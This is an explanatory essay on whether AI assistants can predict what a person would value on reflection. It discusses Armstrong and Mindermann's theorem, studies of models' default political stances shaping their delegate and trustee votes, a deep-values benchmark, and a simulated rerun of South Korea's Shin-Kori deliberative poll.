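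Suppose a woman who donates to a shelter hears one argument about doing the most good and another about loyalty. If she hears the argument about doing the most good first, she accepts it, rejects the one about loyalty and moves her money to malaria nets. If she hears the argument about loyalty first, she accepts it and keeps giving to the shelter. Either way, she has heard both arguments, her beliefs don't contradict each other, and hearing the arguments again won't change her mind. So a procedure that only requires her to consider all the arguments allows both verdicts.

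The ice cream testers varied the order to account for its effect. An assistant could model Ruth hearing the arguments in both orders, but it would have two verdicts and no rule for choosing between them. Splitting the money equally wouldn't follow either principle, so neither modeled Ruth would endorse it. The assistant might also be wrong about how Ruth responds to arguments. If the last argument she hears usually persuades her, each order leads to the opposite of the verdict the assistant predicted.

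Different procedures might still agree on many questions. Carlsmith doubts that any plausible idealized version of himself would want to eat as many bricks as possible, so devoting his life to that would be a mistake by all those versions' standards. Nearly every way of reflecting would lead Ruth to reject a savings account run by a fraudster. The assistant doesn't need to know which procedure is right to answer questions like these.

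Carlsmith argues that where the procedures disagree, there may be no hidden fact about what Ruth truly values. She can treat her possible future selves as advisers, but she has to decide which of them to follow, and by doing so she partly decides who to become. If that is right, an assistant that predicts a single verdict in such a case makes that decision for her.

Deferring to a process of reflection makes sense for a person who has few settled views. If all good processes lead to the same conclusion, that person gains by following one, and if they don't, no result is better than another, so the person loses nothing. But if Ruth is already certain that she cares about the shelter, she could lose something that matters to her by deferring to a process that happens to change her mind.

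### Why behavior doesn't reveal values

Even if everyone agreed to correct Ruth's errors and keep her values, the assistant would have to tell the two apart by studying what she does. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behavior alone isn't enough to do this, even for an observer who knows what a person would do in every situation.

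One model divides a person into two parts. A *reward function*, R, gives each action in each situation a number that represents how much the person values it. A *planner*, p, turns the reward function into behavior, and it includes all the person's reasoning, habits and biases. This behavior is the *policy*, π, which specifies what the person does in every situation, so p(R) = π. An observer knows π and wants to recover R.

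For example, Ruth receives a bonus every year and can either leave it in her current account or move it to a savings account that pays interest. She has always left it in her current account. At least three descriptions fit this record.

| Description | Value of leaving it | Value of moving it | How she chooses | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | 0 | Picks the option she values more | Leaves it |
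| Biased | 0 | 1 | Leaves things as they are unless moving is better by more than 2 | Leaves it |
| Contrary | −1 | 0 | Picks the option she values less | Leaves it |

The rational description matches the earlier explanation that Ruth chose to leave her savings idle, and the biased description matches the explanation that she neglected them. The contrary Ruth would prefer to move the money but always does the opposite of what she values. To serve her values, an assistant should leave the money alone if she is rational and move it if she is biased or contrary.

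Watching her make the same choice for another ten years wouldn't help, and watching her in a new situation may not either. Suppose the bank offers a bonus for moving the money, and this time she moves it. All three descriptions still fit. If the offer adds 3 to the value of moving, the rational Ruth moves the money because 3 is more than 1, and the biased Ruth moves it because moving is now better by 4. The contrary Ruth dislikes the offer, which lowers the value of moving to −3, and she moves the money because −3 is less than −1.

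The general proof is short. For any behavior and any reward function, one can define a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces that behavior. Together, the planner and reward function fit the observations perfectly, so the observations don't rule out any reward function. An assistant that acts on the wrong reward function can also perform badly. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier result about *regret*, the gap between what an agent achieves and the best it could have achieved. Whatever the assistant does, there is some reward function on which its regret is at least half the largest regret possible.

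When many theories fit the same data, scientists often prefer the simplest one, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann show that simplicity isn't enough to identify the right planner and reward function. They measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that produces both. If a pair fits Ruth, a short extra instruction that runs the planner on the reward function will reproduce her behavior. The pair therefore can't be much simpler than the behavior itself.

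Some absurd pairs come very close to this minimum. One combines a planner that ignores rewards with a reward function that gives zero to everything, so Ruth values nothing. Another gives a reward of 1 to whatever Ruth does in each situation and 0 to everything else, with a planner that picks the action with the highest immediate reward, so she never makes a mistake. Reversing the signs in both parts gives a third pair, in which everything she does is a mistake.

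Reversing signs also produces a rival to the correct description of Ruth, whatever the correct one is. A few extra instructions can reverse the sign of every value and have the planner reverse it again before choosing. The new values and planner together produce the same behavior and are about as complex as the originals, but they give a negative value to everything Ruth loves.

These results depend on using a programming language in which such operations are short. In a language designed to make the correct pair short, its program could be a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that the correct pair is much more complex than the absurd ones, because human biases take a lot of information to describe. In anchoring, for example, an irrelevant number affects how much people will pay for something, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for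 wine. If they are right, preferring simpler pairs would count against the correct one.

An assistant could predict what Ruth will say in March without contradicting the theorem, which assumes an observer who can already predict all of her behavior, including her answers. The problem is deciding which of her answers are mistakes. The assistant could in principle predict her answer after a procedure that only gives her a month to read about charities, without separating her errors from her values. But a procedure that removes her biases requires that separation, and so it requires what Armstrong and Mindermann call *normative assumptions*, beliefs about which values are likely and what counts as roughly rational behavior.

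Even if an assistant asks Ruth, it still has to infer what she values, because her answer is also behavior, and if she is contrary she might say the opposite of what she values. But the assistant can also follow her answer because it is her choice, without treating it as evidence of anything. This difference becomes important for unconscious patients.

### What language models add

Hardly anyone would take the contrary Ruth seriously. People constantly judge each other's aims and mistakes, and their judgments often agree. Language models are trained on a huge amount of writing in which people admit regrets, make excuses and explain why a friend did something foolish. A natural reply to the theorem is therefore that these models have already learned how people err.

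A model with that knowledge would rule out the contrary Ruth at once and could identify what other evidence to look for. If Ruth has complained to her sister about the low interest, or has twice started to open a savings account and never finished, the biased description becomes more likely than the rational one. Armstrong and Mindermann themselves hope that a few minimal assumptions will let an AI infer the rest from enough data.

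But more writing doesn't remove the need for those few assumptions. When someone writes that they should have moved their money years ago, the sentence is one more piece of behavior. It is evidence of a mistake only if people usually mean such sentences and their later view is better than their earlier one. Human readers assume both, and a model that learns to judge as they do acquires the same assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann similarly conclude that, since the theorem also applies to human observers, people who agree about each other's errors must share assumptions they didn't learn from observation.

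People also disagree about some errors, so we can't simply build one human view of mistakes into a model. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behavior in systematically different ways. In another study, participants disagreed about the rational response to the Allais paradox, a set of choices between gambles in which many people break a standard rule of decision theory, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one of the answers. The order of survey questions can also change how people assess their own values.

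Some people would call keeping most of $90,000 in cash a bias, and others would call it prudent for a doctor who might leave medicine. A model trained on both opinions will probably favor one of them, because of its training texts or its developer's later training. The assumption that rules out the contrary Ruth is fairly safe. The choice between the rational and the biased Ruth is much closer, so the model's leaning could determine what happens to her money.

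### Whether a simulation can reflect for someone

Even if the assistant got all of this right, including the procedure, the order and the way Ruth changes her mind, some people would deny that its prediction was her verdict. They think she has no considered preference about her giving until she has worked one out, and that she has the authority to decide how to do so, including what to read, whom to talk to and when to stop. On this view, the assistant could at most predict the outcome of a process that she would set up herself. If that process amounts to several years of living, the assistant may be able to predict the outcome only by simulating those years in detail, along with the people she would talk to. A quicker method could leave out the part of the process that makes the verdict hers.

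Others reply that a good enough simulation of reflection is itself reflection. If a computer weighs every consideration Ruth would have weighed, and each has the same effect on the outcome, then the thinking has taken place, and it shouldn't matter that it took place outside her brain. The argument is plausible for a simulation that reproduces her reasoning, but it doesn't apply to a program that has only learned that doctors like Ruth usually keep control of their donations, since that program may predict her answer correctly without weighing any of her reasons. A language model that writes out Ruth's deliberations is harder to classify, because the text may read like her reasoning without following the course her own thoughts would take.

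Even if the simulation is perfect, it is unclear whether Ruth herself has done the reflecting. If the simulated Ruth is conscious, she is arguably a second person with the first one's memories. Ruth might reasonably trust this second person more than anyone else. But Ruth wouldn't have weighed the arguments herself, and she couldn't defend or revise the conclusion until the second person explained it. The assistant would also have created a person to answer a question about charities, and would presumably end her existence afterwards.

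Yudkowsky wanted to avoid creating people in this way, and noted that he could roughly imagine what others would do without creating new people in his head. He conceded that a ban on conscious simulations might limit how accurately an AI could predict individuals. It might also bias the results, for example on the moral question of which simulations are conscious. He hoped that humanity as a whole would be easier to predict than any one person, but this doesn't help Ruth's assistant, which has to predict one person.

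A sufficiently accurate prediction might also respect Ruth's authority anyway. If she wants to reach her own verdict, an assistant that understands her will predict this and leave the decision to her. Similarly, in Yudkowsky's proposal, if people's extrapolated volitions rejected the idea of acting on extrapolated volitions, the AI would replace itself with something they preferred or shut down. But the assistant would have to weigh Ruth's wish to decide for herself against her wishes for a good result and for some peace, and "Stop asking me" looks like evidence against the first wish.

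Yudkowsky didn't think the AI's conclusions would have moral authority over anyone, so people who disagreed with them would have no duty to change their minds. He guessed that the AI would limit itself to something like emergency first aid while humanity worked out its own future. He also thought the AI might harm people by arguing with them or showing them its reasoning, because they should develop their own philosophies. That rule would suit Ruth's assistant poorly, since she has to see its picture of her to correct it.

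He worried that people who kept consulting their extrapolated volitions might one day learn that they had no other way of answering questions. An assistant that chose Ruth's charities for ten years without consulting her could face a version of this problem, because its best evidence of how she thinks about giving would be ten years old.

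## AI voters as delegates and trustees: how a model's own views enter the prediction

A language model will usually take a position on a political question even when it isn't representing anyone. This position is its *default stance*. When the model predicts what a particular person would want on reflection, it may use its default stance to fill in what it doesn't know about that person. In *From Delegates to Trustees*, Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025) measured how closely models' votes on behalf of invented Americans matched the models' default stances.

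In political theory, a *delegate* votes as the people they represent would vote, while a *trustee* votes for whatever they judge to be best for those people. Edmund Burke defended trustees in 1774, when he told the electors of Bristol that a representative betrays them if he sacrifices his judgment to their opinion. Ruth's assistant would be acting as a delegate if it did what it expected her to say, and as a trustee if it did what it judged to be good for her.

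### A hundred invented voters

GPT-4o generated demographic details for 100 people and then wrote a biography for each. The group included 39 Democrats, 36 Republicans and 25 independents. One of the Democrats, Carlos Ramirez, is a 29-year-old manager at a tech firm who volunteers at his church and plays in a local soccer league. Four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku) then voted on behalf of all 100 people.

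They voted on fifteen policies. Ten were contested, with no clear agreement among experts, such as raising the minimum wage, regulating abortion more strictly and increasing immigration. Experts largely agree on the other five, which concerned genetically modified food, school vaccination, tariffs, fluoride in drinking water and carbon emissions. Each policy also had a reversed wording. For example, a voter who wanted a pension for everybody over 65 should vote against the statement that people should earn their pensions individually.

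To find each model's default stance, the researchers gave it no biography and asked whether each policy would benefit society as a whole. The models' answers on contested policies were mostly liberal. Their answers on the other five policies matched the experts' views, except that Claude Sonnet answered No to allowing genetically modified foods "because they are safe to consume". It also answered No to banning them.

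In the delegate condition, a model read a biography and predicted how that person would vote. In the trustee condition, the model scored from 0 to 100 how well off the person would be at different times if the policy passed and if it failed, and a formula turned the scores into a vote. The researchers used five phrasings of the delegate prompt and six of the trustee prompt, because small changes in wording can change a model's answers.

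### From scores to a vote

Three of the trustee prompts asked for a score for each of six five-year periods, covering 30 years in all. If u₀ is the score for the first period and u₅ the score for the last, the total utility is

U(α) = u₀ + αu₁ + α²u₂ + α³u₃ + α⁴u₄ + α⁵u₅

where α is a number between 0 and 1. The trustee votes Yes if the total is higher when the policy passes than when it fails, and otherwise votes No. With α = 1 all six periods count equally, and with α = 0 only the first counts. Suppose a policy would give someone a score of 40 for the first five years and 60 in every later period, while rejecting it would give 50 throughout. With α = 1 the totals are 340 and 300, so the vote is Yes. With α = 0.5 they are about 98.1 and 98.4, and the vote is No.

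The other three prompts asked only for a short-term and a long-term score. Fulay and colleagues print the formula for combining them as U(α) = αu_short + (1 − α)u_long, which ignores the long term when α = 1. That is the opposite of the first formula, where a larger α gives the future more weight. Yet the researchers average the results of both methods at the same α, and they describe the votes at α = 1 as weighted toward the long term. The printed formula therefore probably has its weights swapped. If the analysis really used it as printed, the averages would mix far-sighted votes from one method with short-sighted votes from the other. With α as the weight on the long term, the formula is

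U(α) = (1 − α)u_short + αu_long

One of the voters, Maria, is a Republican manager at an arts organization who lives with and cares for her elderly parents. As her delegate, Claude predicted that she would vote against universal healthcare because of her politics and business background. As her trustee, it scored a Yes vote 55 in the short term and 70 in the long term, since guaranteed coverage could help as her parents aged. It scored a No vote 75 in the short term and 50 in the long term.

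| Weight on the long term (α) | Utility of Yes | Utility of No | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55 | 75 | No |
| 0.4 | 61 | 65 | No |
| 0.5 | 62.5 | 62.5 | No, because a tie counts as No |
| 0.6 | 64 | 60 | Yes |
| 1 | 70 | 50 | Yes |

Maria's vote depends on α, the weight given to the future, so whoever sets α decides her vote. But giving the future more weight doesn't explain every difference between delegates and trustees. Margaret, a staunch Republican in poor health, helps support her daughter and grandchildren. As her delegate, GPT-4o predicted that she would vote against a universal state pension because she believes in self-reliance. As her trustee, it scored Yes at 85 and 90 and No at 50 and 40, so Yes wins whatever the value of α. The predicted vote changed because the model was now estimating how the pension would affect her finances, and self-reliance didn't appear in its explanation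 of the scores.

### How far the votes moved

On contested policies, the trustees agreed with their model's default stance considerably more often than the delegates did.

| Model | Delegate votes matching the default | Long-term trustee votes matching the default |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% |

The change was especially large for increasing immigration, which all four models favored by default. Averaged across the models, support rose from 59% of delegate votes to 92% of trustee votes. Some other votes moved away from the default. By default, Claude Haiku opposed using race and gender as factors in hiring and admissions, but its opposition fell from 57% of delegate votes to 26% of trustee votes.

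Part of the movement may come from a tendency to answer Yes. Nearly all of GPT-4o mini's trustee votes supported keeping tariffs low, but when the wording was reversed, 97% supported raising them. Its trustee votes on contested policies matched its defaults 94% of the time with the original wordings, where the default was usually Yes, but only 51% with the reversed ones. Fulay and colleagues noticed that it was inconsistent on tariffs and genetically modified food, and they suspect it wasn't capable enough to produce reliable scores. That tendency can't explain Claude Sonnet's results in the same way, because its agreement rose with both the original wordings (from 58% to 74%) and the reversed ones (from 57% to 70%).

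The larger models generally showed a bigger difference between delegates and trustees. On contested policies, the difference was 20 percentage points for GPT-4o and about half that for GPT-4o mini, but the Claude models were closer together, at 15 points for Sonnet and 13 for Haiku. The researchers suggest that larger models may be better at representing distinct people, which would help the delegates, and may also have stronger biases of their own.

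The votes cast for Republicans changed most. On contested policies, only 19% of their delegate votes matched the default, compared with 62% of their trustee votes. Agreement with the default rose from 78% to 81% for independents and fell from 92% to 86% for Democrats. Republicans made up 36 of the 100 voters, so the change in their votes was enough to produce the whole average increase. Agreement also rose more for people earning under $50,000 (from 54% to 76%) than for those earning over $100,000 (from 73% to 78%).

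On questions where experts largely agree, trustee votes were usually closer to the experts' view than delegate votes were. Support for restricting carbon emissions rose from about 75% of delegate votes to nearly 100% of trustee votes. Agreement with the experts rose from 68% to 87% for Republicans and from 79% to 88% for lower-income voters. GPT-4o mini was again an exception, because its trustee votes were on average further from the experts' view than its delegate votes.

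### Bias or a forecast of informed opinion

The rise from 59% to 92% on immigration has at least two explanations. The model may have attributed its own opinion to people who don't share it, or it may have correctly predicted what they would think if they knew more about how immigration affects wages, public services and their own families. If the prediction was correct, agreement with the default wouldn't be evidence of a mistake, because the model and an informed voter would have reached the same view from the same facts. Either explanation would account for higher agreement, and the design can't distinguish them on a contested question because the voters are invented, so nobody can inform them and ask again.

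The expert questions don't separate the explanations either, because the defaults on them nearly always matched the experts' views. A model that gave every voter its own opinion would have looked well informed on vaccines and biased on immigration. Expert agreement also covers only part of what these voters have to decide. Someone could accept that fluoride protects teeth and still object, after long thought, to the government adding it to everybody's water.

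Comparing models with different defaults provides a weak test of whether trustee votes follow the model's own view. On the minimum wage, Claude Sonnet's default was against an increase, while the other three models' defaults were in favor. Support was higher among trustees than delegates for all four models. For Claude Sonnet it rose from 64% to 72%, so its trustee votes didn't simply copy its default. On longer prison terms for violent crime, only GPT-4o mini's default was in favor. Its support rose from 41% among delegates to 91% among trustees, while trustee support from the other three models was between 21% and 46%. The defaults do seem to matter here, although GPT-4o mini's tendency to answer Yes could account for much of its increase.

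Even a perfect trustee of this kind wouldn't predict what people would decide on reflection, because it estimates only how a policy affects the voter's own welfare. Margaret might study pensions for a year, accept that she would be better off with one, and still vote No because she thinks people should provide for themselves. Other voters choose what they think is best for the country. An assistant that scored only the effects on Ruth's own wellbeing might well advise her to stop giving to charity. The trustee condition is closer to the constitution's concern about reliance that isn't in a person's interest than to its test of what the person would endorse.

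### Changing the default to see who follows

A better way to test whether a default influences a prediction is to change the default and keep the person the same. Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues (2024) had already done this with simulated debates in *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates*. They used a model to write backstories for 40 Republicans and 40 Democrats, who then argued about gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration. Some debates also included a default agent, whose only description was "You are an American". Before the debate and after every round, each agent rated how serious the problem was from 0 to 10.

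The partisans drifted toward the default agent's position. On three of the four topics that position was closer to the Democrats', so the Republicans moved the most. The partisans drifted even when the default agent took no part, so its persuasion can't explain the change. Republicans who talked only to other Republicans also drifted, becoming more moderate. Taubenfeld and colleagues contrast this with an experiment in England in which like-minded partisans became more polarized after talking to each other.

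The researchers then trained one of their models, Mistral 7B, on 2,000 answers it had produced while playing a partisan. After training on Republican answers, the default agent's final rating of racism as a problem fell from 8.4 to between 5.1 and 0.4, depending on the training method. In debates about climate change and illegal immigration, the Republican and Democratic agents also moved in the Republican direction, although their backstories hadn't changed. This is causal evidence that a model's stance affects how it simulates people. But the agents were debating, not estimating anyone's welfare, so the experiment shows that bias is a plausible explanation for Fulay and colleagues' result, but not how much of the result it explains.

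Taubenfeld and colleagues used GPT-3.5 and two small open models, but later work is consistent with their findings. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Bandaru and colleagues in which debates between AI agents converged on left-leaning positions even when the agents had opposing identities. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) compares debates among six agents with monologues in newer models, including GPT-6-sol. Agents changed sides in 41–50% of cases in debates and 39–44% in monologues. For five of the six models, the average final count on each side differed by less than half an agent between the two formats.

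Most of the changes of mind therefore didn't require anyone else's arguments. They could come from the model's default stance, the agent's own reasoning about the question, or randomness. Debate did have some effect on individuals, since GPT-6-sol's agents differed 4.6 percentage points more between a debate and a monologue than between two monologues. If an assistant simulated Ruth talking to her sister about the handover and the simulated Ruth changed her mind, the sister's arguments might have had little influence.

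### Checking delegates against real votes

Fulay and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't check even the delegate votes, because Maria and the other voters weren't real people. GPT-4o also predicted the votes of people it had invented itself. All four models have since been superseded, so the exact percentages are weak evidence about current models.

Researchers can at least check delegates against real people's votes. Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026), in *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, profiles of Americans who had reported their votes in the 2012, 2016 or 2020 presidential election. The profiles included race, gender, age, education, ideology and interest in politics. The models predicted about 85% of individual votes correctly, but for some groups they misjudged the Democratic share of the vote by 10 percentage points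 or more.

A model can predict most people's votes correctly and still get a group's total wrong, because its errors may all go in the same direction. Suppose a group of 100 people splits evenly between Democrats and Republicans, and a model gets 15 votes wrong. If it mistakes eight Republicans for Democrats and seven Democrats for Republicans, it predicts 51 Democratic votes, which is almost right. If it mistakes 15 Republicans for Democrats, it predicts 65. Asking the model several times and taking the majority answer doesn't help when it makes the same mistake every time, and Qi and colleagues found that this didn't reduce the group errors. Telling the model to be fair didn't reduce them either, and could even double the error for a group.

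Including demographic details in people's profiles sometimes made Claude's predictions about groups worse. Removing gender reduced its largest error for a gender group by 42%, and removing education reduced its largest error for an education group by 64%, which suggests that the model was inferring too much from those details. Removing race, however, raised the average group error by more than 40%. None of these changes lowered individual accuracy. Telling an assistant that Ruth is a doctor could similarly help or hurt its predictions, depending on how much it generalizes about doctors.

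Qi and colleagues also cite a voter simulation by Yu and colleagues that exaggerated the differences between demographic groups. If Fulay and colleagues' delegates exaggerated party differences in a similar way, the 19% figure for Republicans would be too low. The increase to 62% would then overstate how far the trustees moved from what real Republicans think.

### Inferring a value from choices

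A model can infer a lot from a person's political party. But an assistant may have only a record of someone's choices, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that choices can't reveal a person's values without further assumptions. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tests what language models assume in that situation. It distinguishes *deep values*, which people want to have when they reflect, from *shallow preferences*, such as liking formal or informal language. In one example, a patient keeps choosing doctors who take time to explain the treatment options, and all of these doctors happen to specialize in family medicine. An assistant could conclude that the patient wants explanations or wants family doctors.

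The benchmark, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, tests how a model resolves this ambiguity. The model sees up to 40 choices by a user between two AI agents. In one set, the user always prefers an agent that avoids harm and gives frequent updates to one that corrects past errors and gives infrequent updates. The test question swaps the update frequencies, so the agent that corrects errors now gives frequent updates. If the model predicts that the user will still choose the agent that avoids harm, it has generalized the value, whereas the other prediction means it has generalized the preference for frequent updates.

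Nine models generalized the value in 30% of cases, below the 50% expected from guessing. The rates ranged from 23% for GPT-4.1 mini to 40% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones overall, and showing more choices made almost no difference. Telling the models to follow the user's underlying values raised the rate to 33%. Asking them to reason step by step lowered it to 25%, and they often mentioned the surface features in their written reasons.

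The user's past choices fit both explanations perfectly, and someone who has always picked frequent updates may really want them, so these figures don't mean that the models were wrong 70% of the time. Ashkinaze and colleagues call this overlap a worst case, since values and surface features rarely coincide so completely in real life, and they accept that predicting the value-based choice isn't always reasonable. The low rates show that the models leaned consistently one way when the evidence was balanced, as they did on contested policies. The models from different developers gave the same answer 72% of the time, so a second company's model would often repeat the first one's assumption.

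The newest model tested was GPT-4.1, and there don't appear to be any published results for later ones.

The researchers also simply told models which value a user cared about. The models then picked the option that matched it 95% of the time, although this task was easier because no past choices favored the other option.

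## The Shin-Kori nuclear poll: simulated deliberation compared with a real one

Maria and Margaret don't exist, so nobody could give them a month to study pensions and then ask them to vote again. In a *deliberative poll*, organizers survey a random sample of real citizens, give them balanced information, bring them together to discuss it, and then survey them again.

James Fishkin, the political scientist who developed deliberative polling, explains in Korea JoongAng Daily's *Why deliberative polling?* that a deliberative poll should show what citizens would conclude if they could consider an issue properly. In his procedure, participants read vetted briefing materials, talk in small moderated groups, and question experts who disagree with each other. Because people actually do this, their later answers provide the ground truth that most predictions of reflection lack. Researchers can put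 simulated people through a similar procedure and compare their answers with the real ones.

### South Korea's poll in 2017

Moon Jae-in became president of South Korea in 2017 after promising to halt construction of two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. Builders had already completed 28.8% of the work, and stopping it drew protests, so Moon agreed to let a panel of citizens decide. According to *The Effects and Antecedents of Perceived Fairness in the Deliberative Process* (2021), interviewers phoned 20,006 adults in August and September. The commission in charge chose 500 people from those willing to take part, and 471 completed the process.

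The panel had about a month to prepare. Participedia, an online collection of case studies in public participation, describes a 70-page sourcebook in which each side wrote its own chapter. Half the copies had the two chapters in reverse order. Experts checked the numbers in the chapters but not the rest of the arguments. The panel could also watch eleven video lectures and send questions to specialists on both sides.

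From October 13 to 15, the participants met in person for four sessions. In each session they heard presentations from both sides, talked for an hour in groups of nine or ten, and asked the presenters questions. Many complained that the hour was too short, partly because each group had to spend some of it agreeing on its questions.

The commission surveyed people in four waves, starting with the phone survey. Wave 2 covered knowledge and trust in sources but didn't ask whether to resume construction. The panel studied the materials, then answered wave 3 on arriving for the three-day meeting and wave 4 at the end. Among those who chose a side, 57.0% favored resuming in wave 1, 59.3% in wave 3 and 59.2% in wave 4. On a final question that allowed no undecided answers, 59.5% chose resuming and 40.5% chose halting (Jung, 2017). The government then restarted construction.

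Many participants changed their answers even though these overall percentages stayed stable. 김, 김 and colleagues (2018), in *신고리 원전 공론조사 데이터 분석을 통한 기술 시민권 탐색*, followed the 471 participants through the waves and found that 197 ended with a different answer from their first. Of the 161 who began undecided or unsure, 81 ended in favor of resuming and 73 in favor of halting. Another 23 people switched from halting to resuming, and 10 switched the other way. Much of this change came late. Kim, Lee and Ngumo (2019), in *Analysis of the results of Participatory Surveys for Public Deliberation*, count about 130 undecided participants before the three-day meeting and about 13 after it.

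A forecaster who assumed that deliberation would change nothing would have missed the panel's final share by only about two percentage points. The same assumption would have produced much larger errors in other polls. PA Times' *Energy Solutions* reports that in Japan's 2012 deliberative poll on nuclear power, support for abandoning it rose from 32.6% to 41.1% after participants received the materials and to 46.7% after they met. Stanford CDDRL's *National Deliberative Poll® in South Korea Shows Wide Support for Electoral Reform* describes a later South Korean poll in which support for more proportional seats in parliament rose from 27% to 70%. A useful simulation would have to predict which deliberations would produce such large shifts.

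### The simulated panel

Jang, Min and colleagues reran the Shin-Kori poll with language models in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*. For each of six models, they built 498 agents, each based on a real respondent to the phone survey. They chose respondents to match the panel's mix of first answers, sex and age. Each agent's profile gave the respondent's age, sex, province, occupation and party, but not their answer about the reactors.

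The agents answered the reactor question, read a short summary of each side's case, and answered again. They then debated for three rounds in 83 groups of six. For three of the models, the table shows the share favoring resumption among those who chose a side.

| | At the start | After information | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0% | 59.3% | 59.2% |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0% | 41.0% | 44.2% |
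| Claude-Haiku-5.5 | 51.4% | 34.7% | 36.9% |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0% | 61.4% | 43.0% |

Across the six models, the agents' initial support for resuming ranged from 29% to 89%. After the debates, a majority of agents in every model favored halting, and the results were 10 to 29 points away from the real panel's. Predicting no change would have been more accurate than any of the models.

Comparing simulated agents with the real panel at only one stage can make a simulation seem to work when it doesn't. After Qwen's agents read the summaries, their support was only two points from the panel's, but it had fallen 28 points while the panel's had risen slightly. Claude's agents started close to the panel but moved away from it as soon as they read the arguments.

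The models correctly identified which group was more favorable to nuclear power in 17 to 21 of 21 comparisons between groups that clearly differed, such as men and women or supporters of different parties. They were much worse at estimating how favorable each group was, with average errors of 10 to 32 points.

Jang and colleagues found a similar weakness when they tested 640 Korean personas on eight questions from national surveys about the environment and the low birthrate. GPT-6-sol's answers differed on average by 29 points from those of real demographic groups. Its personas also varied too little. Given one of the original questionnaires, two personas of the same sex, age group, education and region picked the same two options 46–47% of the time, compared with 4–8% for two real people.

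Adding more biography didn't make the personas more accurate on average. Those with only four demographic details were 30 points from the real survey, and those with a full life story were 31 points away. On whether to favor renewable energy or recycling technology, adding life stories cut support for renewables from 76% to 12%; the real figure was 51%. An assistant with years of Ruth's messages has much better material than these fictional life stories, but a longer description doesn't guarantee a better prediction.

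### What moved the agents

As the previous section described, agents in the debates on other policies changed sides nearly as often when they heard nobody else as when they heard other agents. Jang and colleagues repeated that comparison with the reactor agents and ran further controls, some of them in the policy debates, to find out why the agents changed sides.

In a *sealed monologue*, an agent speaks for three rounds but sees only its own earlier statements. If the debates had changed opinions mainly through exchange, the monologues should have ended with a different level of support for the reactors. For four of the six models, the final share in favor differed by less than three points between the two formats. The largest difference was nine points, for Claude-Haiku-5.5, so hearing other agents mattered somewhat. But the monologues also produced majorities for halting in all six models,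 without any arguments from other agents.

Asking the agents again without letting them speak measures how much their answers change by chance. In the policy debates, 16% of answers changed this way, with a range of 5% to 30% across models. But groups that began evenly split stayed close to even when simply asked again, whereas most debates and monologues ended with a clear majority. Random variation therefore can't explain the drift in one direction. The drift appeared once the agents put their reasons into words, which fits the earlier finding that simulated partisans drift toward a model's default stance. Jang and colleagues don't report the models' default stances on the reactors, so this explanation is unconfirmed here.

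In another control, the researchers added one line reminding agents of their starting position. In the policy debates, 40–50% of agents changed sides without this line. With it, 0–27% did, depending on the model and on how the researchers had assigned the position. The line should not have had such a large effect if the agents had been weighing the arguments.

The reminder also brought the reactor simulation closer to the real result, with final shares between 43% and 54%. This time it contained the respondent's real answer from the phone survey. Of the agents that received it, 30–49% had by then picked the other side, and at least 88% of those went back to their respondent's answer. The improvement came mostly from copying the survey answers. Copying works well when deliberation leaves overall opinion unchanged, as in this poll, but it would have failed in the poll on electoral reform.

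To test how much the speaker mattered, the researchers showed each agent the same argument against its position under different labels. With GPT-6-sol, 93% of agents switched sides when the argument was labeled as their own last statement, about 75% when it had no label, 34% when it was attributed to an expert, and 18% when it was attributed to another participant. All six models gave a fellow participant's argument less weight than an unlabeled one. Real people may discount each other too, and there is no matching measurement for the panel. But if agents mostly follow their own statements, a simulated group discussion can hardly show what people learn from each other.

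Finally, the models might have remembered the outcome. When Jang and colleagues asked them directly, without a profile, all six correctly answered that the panel had recommended resuming, but they could still fail to reach that result when simulating its members. To check whether memory had influenced the simulation, the researchers repeated it with a fictional plant called Garam. No model came more than two points closer to the real result, and three moved further away. GPT-6-luna's final support for resuming fell from 45% to 19%, so the real name had strongly affected its answers, but the test can't show whether the name prompted a memory of the poll or other associations with the site.

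### Why the transcripts gave no warning

Someone who read the debates without knowing the real result would have had little reason to doubt the simulation. Jang and colleagues had two other language models score GPT-6-sol's policy debates using measures from research on human deliberation. The measures covered whether speakers gave reasons, appealed to the common good, respected opposing views and responded to one another. On a scale from 0 to 1, responsiveness rose from 0.70 in the first round to 0.94 in the third. By the end, 76% of agents had given reasons for both sides.

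The researchers also compared ordinary debates, in which 47% of agents changed sides, with debates in which a stated starting position kept every agent from changing sides. The debates in which no agent changed sides looked more open-minded. They scored higher for respect and responsiveness, and 86% of their agents argued both sides, compared with 61% in the ordinary debates.

When two of the researchers rated some of the same statements for these scores, they agreed only slightly better than chance on how well speakers justified their views, though they agreed much more on respect. The scores also come from the policy debates, where no real panel had deliberated, so nobody knows the right endpoint. But the reactor agents debated with the same instructions, and the right endpoint is known for their debate.

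Jang and colleagues' results give no reason to expect models to write plausible accounts of someone's reflection mainly when the conclusion is right, so an account's plausibility is weak evidence for its conclusion. Suppose Ruth's assistant writes a conversation in which she weighs a quieter life against her attachment to the animal shelter, listens to her sister's objections and decides to keep control of her giving. A mistake about her finances would be a reason to doubt the decision. But a fair, thoughtful conversation that sounds like Ruth mainly shows that the assistant can write one, and it could probably write an equally convincing one in which she hands everything over.

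### How fair the comparison is

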